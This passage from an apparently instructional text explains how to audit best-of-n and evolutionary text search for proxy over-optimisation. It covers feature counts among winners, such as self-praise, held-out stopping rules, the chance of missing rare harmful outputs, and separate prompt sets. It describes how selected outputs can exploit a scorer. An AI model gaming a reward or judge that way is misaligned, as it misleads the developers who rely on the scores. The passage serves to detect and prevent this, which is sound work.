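7. Count suspicious features among the winners and in the whole pool. If self-praise appears in 5% of drafts and 45% of winners, the score favours it. Also read the winners that the two judges disagree about most, because they may reveal features that nobody thought to count.
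8. Use the smallest n after which the human win rate no longer clearly improves.

With 50 comparisons for each n, this audit can detect a serious failure but not a slight decline. It can also miss rare harms. If one winner in 200 contains a dangerous claim, 50 winners will include at least one only 22% of the time. Where a single bad text matters, the developer has to check many more winners, but only for that fault, which is quicker than judging overall quality.

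In evolutionary search, the number of generations plays the role of n. The program saves its best texts every few generations, and a held-out evaluator scores them. Wahi's program gives a warning when the pass rate rises on the cases used in the search but not on the ones set aside. A similar rule for text would end the search after two consecutive checks in which the proxy score rose but the held-out score did not. The program should then return the text from the last check where the held-out score improved, because later texts may be worse.

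Using a held-out evaluator to decide when to stop makes it part of the selection process. If the program picks the best of 20 saved versions by that evaluator's score, the winning score is also partly luck. Acharya and colleagues therefore use three sets of examples, one to guide revisions, one to choose among the results and one for the final report. The equivalent for text is to save the human comparison for the end and run it on prompts not used in the search. If the result is bad and the developer changes the scoring method, the next audit needs new prompts.
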